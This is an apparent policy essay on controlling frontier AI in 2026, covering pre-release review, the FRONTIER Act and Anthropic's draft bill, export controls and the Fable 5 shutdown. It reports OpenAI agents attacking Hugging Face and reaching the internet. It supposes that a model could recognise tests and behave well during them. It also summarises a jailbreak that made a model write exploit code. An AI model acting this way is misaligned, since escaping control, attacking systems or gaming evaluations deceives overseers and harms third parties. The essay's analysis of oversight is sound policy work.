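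The public knows about the criteria only through leaks. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but one of her sources said that the government had defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments and company staff have limited access to them. Limiting staff access would be valuable, because laws about release often don't cover what a company does with a model in-house. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

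All this came on top of existing voluntary tests. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past them.

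It is debatable how voluntary this is. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank the Abundance Institute, objects that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't stop the NSA from labeling it, using a benchmark that the developer "can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The label alone creates no legal duty. But in the same month as the order, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats these events as proof that the order set up an involuntary licensing regime.

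That reading of the order goes too far, since the government used other powers to restrict Anthropic's models. But the government could also use those powers against a company that declined to take part, and the clause ruling out licensing gives such a company little protection.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release, but she distinguishes mere discretion from a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse a government from meeting these requirements. Export rules for encryption, for example, have long stated publicly which key lengths they cover, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The order sets a time limit but meets little of the rest of this standard.

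In the autumn, the White House and several leading companies also published a Joint Commitment. The companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises its flexibility and points out that regulators may be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the commitment doesn't specify what the government may do to a company that falls short, or who decides whether its controls are good enough.

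### What the companies and Congress propose

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make testing by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models. But CAISI would only evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not ... approve or block deployments", as quoted by Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. There is a good argument for separating the two jobs. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and makes recommendations but can't ground aircraft, which may make it easier for airlines to be frank with it. Another agency, however, can ground aircraft. The blueprint called for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" but didn't make clear what should happen if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to release.

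In September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also endorsed mandatory outside reviews. This was a real change, though "gate" could mean that a model must pass a test or only that it must be tested. Diario TI notes that much still depends on what authority Congress gives the evaluators.

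Anthropic proposed a blocking power from the start. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quoted Amodei's view that governments should have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. The framework published with Amodei's essay would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It covers the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic also said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as this framework.

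The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was much more cautious. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge of this, and no other part of the government could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill left out automated AI research, which had been the fourth risk listed in June.

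Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would leave people less protected than they are now, because it would override state laws and require the judge to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from releasing a dangerous model. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) also reports the response of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 deaths. He defended the court's role as a check on abuse but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that a company founded to promote safety shouldn't have offered such a compromise.

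The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its lighter duties resemble California's. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation that holds a government licence, so the bill licenses the inspectors but not the models. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains what the Secretary could do next:

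- A provisional order could halt the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.
- A final order could last 90 days. It would need a written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh one.
- The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer at the bill's threshold for "very large" has revenue of about $5 billion over three years, or $4.6 million a day, so it could hardly afford to ignore an order. A company many times that size might be able to, which is an argument for Anthropic's idea of tying fines to revenue.

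| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | What would they have to show? | When would a court decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody, under the testing scheme | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | After safeguards yet to be written into law |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | After the order |
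| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk | Before the order |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set similar thresholds for harm, and both require the risk to be imminent. The most important difference is whether the model keeps running during a legal dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks Anthropic's draft is reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point and the power to make detailed rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes him conceding that someone who took safety seriously might prefer weaker powers if they didn't trust the president to use the stronger ones well.

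A larger weakness of both bills is that they give the government no clear power to act early on a safety problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents, because the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. But it is doubtful that the agents' behaviour in June, when they had already reached the internet, threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The Secretary would therefore have known about the problem but had no clear power to make OpenAI stop its test.

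Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The dispute over state laws makes this harder. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the broader draft the FRONTIER Act came from was the best federal safety framework yet, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws.

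### What a failed safety test proves

Every power to block a release needs evidence to trigger it, and that evidence will sometimes be wrong. Suppose companies release 40 frontier models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones.

In an average year, the test flags 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 dangerous models and 0.1 × 39 = 3.9 safe ones. Of these 4.8 flagged models, only 0.9/4.8, or about 19%, are dangerous. Although the test classifies 90% of all models correctly, most of its warnings are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

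The warning is still useful. Before the test, a model had a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. Failing raises that to 19%, and passing lowers it to about 0.3%. Few people would board a plane with a 19% chance of crashing, but a law that required the government to prove that a model is probably dangerous would not let it act on one failed test alone. The law's wording therefore matters a lot, because a judge might accept 19% as a "risk" but might not accept it as an "imminent" risk.

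The obvious remedy is to test the flagged models again. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, an average of 0.81 dangerous models and 0.39 safe ones fail both tests each year, so about two-thirds of the models that fail twice are dangerous. But more of the dangerous models get through, roughly one every five years instead of one every ten. The two tests' mistakes may well be related too, since a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass both. The second test should therefore work differently from the first, for instance by examining the model's internal activity.

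An appeals panel also needs new evidence. About four in five developers who appealed against a single failed test would have a safe model. A panel that overturned every order would therefore usually be right, but it would also release nearly every dangerous model that the test had caught. It can do better only if it has evidence beyond the original result, which is a reason to give both the developer and the government enough access to the model to run further tests before the hearing.

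**Speed.** A quick temporary halt allows time to gather that evidence. For every dangerous model the test stops, it also delays about 4.3 safe ones (3.9/0.9). Halting all flagged models is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous one does more than 4.3 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. This is quite likely if the delay is 45 days and the danger is $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. It is much less clear for a permanent ban, because a useful model might have saved many lives. So the law should require little evidence for a short halt and more for each extension. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this, while Anthropic's draft requires the strongest evidence at the start, when the government is least likely to have it.

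If the developer plans to publish the weights, the halt also has to come before release, because nobody can recall published weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which limits the damage from a late decision.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones will be hard to find, since no one should release a suspect model to see whether the test was right. The share of dangerous models matters as much as the quality of the test. If 4 of the 40 models were dangerous, half of the flagged models would be dangerous, and if 10 were, three-quarters would be. As models become more capable, regulators should probably take the same warning more seriously.

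### Objections to a blocking power

Sacks has called Amodei's plan for pacing AI development "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape a regulator to serve their own interests. There are grounds for suspicion. A handful of companies saw the government's secret framework, and Anthropic circulated its bill in confidence. The bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

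The risk of capture is a good reason to look closely at who pays and chooses the evaluators, but it doesn't justify having no law, since companies would then decide everything themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Verifiers can lose their licence if models they have verified turn out not to be safe enough. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might attract customers for years before anyone noticed. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all developers. Anthropic has promised proposals to stop companies from shopping for the least strict auditor, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

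**Rules could entrench large firms** because compliance costs a start-up proportionally more than a giant. The same article reports Sacks's complaint that the lower threshold in Anthropic's bill would affect much of Silicon Valley. Nolan describes a worry among smaller and open-weight developers that customers will prefer models with government approval, which those developers may have no way of getting.

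Size thresholds address most of the first complaint. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which very few companies have. But its emergency orders could apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, however small the company. That combination makes sense, because a small firm can build a dangerous model but can't afford a permanent staff of inspectors. One flaw is that the government could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the compute threshold.

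Officials may lack the expertise to understand the models they judge. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and it lost one director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. An agency that turns away people who have worked at AI companies will struggle to find people who understand frontier models.

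Congress could address this. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The three-year total is only 3% of what a developer must spend on AI over three years to qualify as "very large". It would be enough to check a company's tests and repeat the most important ones, but not to match its research. Lack of expertise is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a power to halt a model. Expertise inside the companies isn't a safe substitute either, since OpenAI's own experts saw their agents' message board and misjudged it.

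**Political abuse** is the most serious of these objections because it is no longer only hypothetical. A California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. A president who disliked a company could call its next model a catastrophic risk, and the company could lose any lead over its rivals during a 45-day halt, even if a court later overturned the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in Lennett's article that such open-ended orders could let officials influence even what models say.

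Still, the president keeps this power even if Congress refuses to pass a law. The government stopped Anthropic's models in June without any AI statute. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to state its reasons for such an order, justify them at a hearing, inform Congress and let the order expire. It would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that fear political abuse should find that safer than the current arrangement, in which most of the criteria are secret.

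An official could get around the protection by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners. Congress could make this harder by applying the same deadlines and court review to any order that takes a frontier model off the market, whatever the stated reason. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, so this would work only if judges were willing to look at the evidence.

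## Control through security restrictions

The US government used export controls to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026. Export controls are one kind of security restriction, and exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile countries. Companies also impose their own restrictions, such as securing their model weights, choosing who may use a new model first, or withholding dangerous findings.

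Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a detailed case for these restrictions in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), shortly before Wang joined Meta. They borrow the term non-proliferation from nuclear arms control, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capable AI could give a small group the skills to make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid.
2. The threat of retaliation may not deter terrorists as it deters states.
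3. Even rival states have therefore cooperated to keep nuclear material and dangerous pathogens away from such groups.
4. Capable AI also depends on a few things that people can guard, above all advanced chips and model weights.
5. So governments should guard those too.

The first three premises are fairly easy to accept. The fourth is much truer of chips than of model weights, and hardly true of ideas.

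### Chips and the cloud loophole

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, so officials can count them and require a licence to ship them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

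But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this loophole. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese and certain other companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).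 Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. Spreading the work out like this would make training a frontier model much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would hardly affect a company that only runs a finished model for its users. So the rule should slow the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

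Enforcement has been poor. Singh cites a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The US government also suspects Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting chips to China, but was slow to act against it. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

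Congress may soon tighten the rules further. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence package. The bills would give Congress a say in sales to China, have the government track where chips end up, and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as the United States does. Tracking is closest to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, because guarding chips requires knowing where they are.

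### Protecting weights from theft

Weights are much harder to guard, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. RAND researchers (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. They estimated, for example, that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-equipped states would have more than an 80% chance. They advised, among other things, keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer employees access to the weights.

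Two and a half years later, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Security at that level may keep out criminals, but probably not a determined state. Anthropic conceded this in August and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)).

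Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can see. Both would slow research, which helps explain why companies put them off. Anthropic has begun to accept some delay. It postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Ynet also notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, which is only mildly reassuring because skilled spies try not to leave evidence.

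The November chip rule also deleted the only US export control specifically for model weights. The Biden administration introduced it in January 2025, and nobody enforced it. Its removal makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement anyway. A legal duty to reach a particular RAND security level would help much more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do a lot more than they do now.

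### Limited access under Project Glasswing

A developer can also keep the weights to itself and restrict who may use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good. In June, the research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

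On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Everyone else could use Fable 5, the same underlying model behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these to block many harmless requests too. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers would then usually reach only harmless material.

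Limited access is more flexible than a chip ban, since the developer can widen or withdraw it within hours. But it means a private company chooses which banks and software makers get protection first. Limited access also works only while the safeguards hold, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards.

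### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak almost immediately. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this, and David Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

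At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

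The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

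Anthropic's account is more credible, even though the company had an obvious interest in playing the danger down. Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have contradicted these results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Still, officials may have known something they couldn't publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak.

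The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to DW, Lutnick's letter named three commitments by Anthropic, which would proactively look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions.

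The jailbreak does not appear in any of the three terms. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The company made broader promises of its own, including early access for government testers to both models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. Executive Order 14409 had made such cooperation voluntary ten days before the directive. Anthropic was already cooperating to some extent, but it offered to do much more while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market.

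### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology that leaves the country. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that can bind one company immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had been this broad.

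Whether access counts as an export is easiest to answer for the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably an export. But ordinary users only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is not. Inside the United States, the regulations count something as an export only if there is a "release" of technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The bureau has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations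 don't count handing over a program in machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. Some individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build a hacking tool that the export rules already control. That might justify banning such answers. It could justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

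Lutnick's letter had other weaknesses. It relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia, yet it shut out Canadians too. It also cited a provision on emerging technologies, and four members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed that provision's public notice process.

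Congress seems to have doubted that remote use was an export. In January the House voted 369–22 to extend export controls to remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports, but the bill had not become law by November. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the vote doesn't prove that the power was missing. But BIS was also careful in its November rule to attach the licence to the chips in a data centre, not to the service the data centre sells.

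No court has settled the question. Legion, a legal software company with engineers in Canada, sued on 23 June but had dropped the case by 7 July because the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The directive probably had a sound legal basis for the weights and a weak one for ordinary users, but the next company to receive such a letter will have to comply before it finds out whether the order is lawful.

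### Control or arbitrary power

There are arguments for what the government did. In a real emergency, the public would need someone who can stop a model within hours, and OpenAI's slow response to its own agents suggests that developers cannot always be relied on to do this. Officials also can't publish a working jailbreak to justify their decision. They changed course in less than three weeks, after the company improved its safeguards.

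But being able to stop a model is not enough for control without a clear goal. Lutnick never stated the goal of his order, so nobody can say whether he achieved it. If he wanted to keep this hacking ability away from foreign adversaries, the order achieved very little, because they could get it from a Chinese model. If he wanted Anthropic to take jailbreak reports more seriously, the order worked, but rules about foreign military intelligence are not meant for that.

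This was also arbitrary power of the kind Philip Pettit warns about in his account of freedom, because it depended on one official's will. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him what his criteria were, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when access could return. Companies need those answers before they release a model. Without them, the safest policy is to stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

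So the directive was mostly an arbitrary use of power, even if the worry behind it was reasonable. The government could have acted just as fast while giving a reason and an end date, as the FRONTIER Act would require, and it could have put the technical details in a classified annex.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Secrecy is easier to defend when the information itself is dangerous. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years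 earlier than they had previously planned.

Anthropic had done the opposite in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone with the code for the HAWK attack can run it and see whether it recovers the keys.

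Outsiders can't do that with the December findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. That is good evidence, but the public has to trust officials who will not say which algorithms are affected.

Withholding the methods was still the right decision. A company can patch a software bug, but a weakness in the mathematics remains until everyone has switched to a different algorithm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so each month of secrecy gives people time to protect new messages. The announcement did reveal to rival laboratories that there was something to find, but the companies could hardly have persuaded the world to replace its cryptography without giving a reason.

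It is less clear who should decide whether such research continues. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography work, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to have continued, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may be true, but if the report is accurate, two companies turned down a request from the agency responsible for protecting the most sensitive US networks. A capable state could also probably break into the companies' computers and steal the findings.

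### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on one model stops mattering once an equally capable model is available for download. Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, and nobody can recall the weights because anyone may have kept a copy. Theft of a model's weights has a similar effect, though only the thief benefits at first.

In the newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of four months since January on its broader index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at roughly 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions.

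Suppose a developer gives a new model only to defenders for *R* months, and open models catch up after *L* months. The defenders' head start is then the smaller of *R* and *L*. If they need *F* months to fix everything the model can find, attackers have *F* minus the head start to exploit what remains, or no time at all if the head start is longer. With *L* at 6.5 months:

| Length of the restriction | Defenders' head start | Months of exposure if fixes take 4 months | Months of exposure if fixes take 12 months |
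|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 | 11 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 | 9 |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 0 | 5.5 |
| 12 months | 6.5 months | 0 | 5.5 |

Restricting access to a model adds no protection once others have a model with the same capabilities. A delay of a few months may be enough to fix ordinary software flaws. But replacing cryptography across the internet will probably take years, so most of the exposure would remain even if the developer never released the model. The same is true of biological weapons unless somebody uses the delay to build defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

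Anthropic limited Mythos-level hacking ability to its chosen partners for about two months before Fable 5 came out, and the safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to extend that head start. The June directive interrupted it. Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, so that delay didn't help defenders get further ahead. For the ability in Amazon's report, *L* was already zero.

The calculation is rough. The lag is an average, a theft could end it overnight, and a tight restriction may lengthen it because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. But the estimate is consistent with recent warnings from defenders. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

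Open models also help both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its servers. But Epoch AI's researchers found in October that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so a defender who publishes a fix now has to deliver it very quickly.

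### Allies, defenders and secrecy

Dangerous AI abilities are harder to contain than nuclear material. Few groups can make enriched uranium even decades after the first bomb, while open models have been catching up with the leading ones within a year. Non-proliferation can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous AI ability but not prevent it. The delay is still valuable if people use it well, and most objections to security restrictions concern what happens during that delay.

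Allies may decide that American models are too risky to depend on. When the US government cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, allied countries lost tools they used for their own cyber defence, and the first partial release went only to American organisations. After the June cutoff, a European hospital network might prefer an open Chinese model that Washington can't switch off. Non-proliferation measures would then have increased demand for models they can't control. The United States could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which allied defenders keep their access in an emergency, and what security they must have in return. Giving more users access would increase the chance of a leak, but allies that feel shut out are less likely to help enforce the chip rules, which depend on Malaysia and Singapore as much as on Washington.

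Limited access also leaves out many defenders. The August letter names hospitals and water treatment plants as likely targets, and few of them would be on a list of 100 trusted partners. They benefit indirectly if their software suppliers are on the list, but only once they install the suppliers' fixes, which many are slow to do. A restricted release would protect more people if it came with money and staff to help these organizations update their systems before the restrictions end.

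The objection to secrecy is harder to answer, because some secrecy is necessary. But there is seldom a good reason to hide who made a decision, under what rule, and when it will end. For cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic could promise to publish their methods once the most important systems have switched to the new standards. Independent cryptographers could then check whether the danger had been as serious as the public was told.

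## Control over whether and how fast more powerful systems are built

Restricting access to a finished model gains a few months, and by then its developer is usually working on a stronger one. Limits on development act earlier, by affecting whether and how soon anyone builds the stronger model.

### Why timing is so difficult

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms, jobs and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have designed streets around something other than the car, but they could hardly have foreseen smog and suburban sprawl. By 1970 planners understood both problems, but cities had already been built around the car. Collingridge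 advised favoring decisions that people can reverse later, rather than trying to predict better.

Frontier AI has a very short early period in which it is still easy to control. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a law that takes three years to pass and come into force would apply to models some 3 × 14 = 42 points above those that existed when it was drafted. Three years is realistic, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. During a wait of 75 days, the middle of a range that Amodei has proposed, the best score would rise by 14 × 75/365, or about 3 points.

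Progress may not stay that steady. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If the index sped up as much, the law would be 84 points behind and the wait would amount to 6 points.

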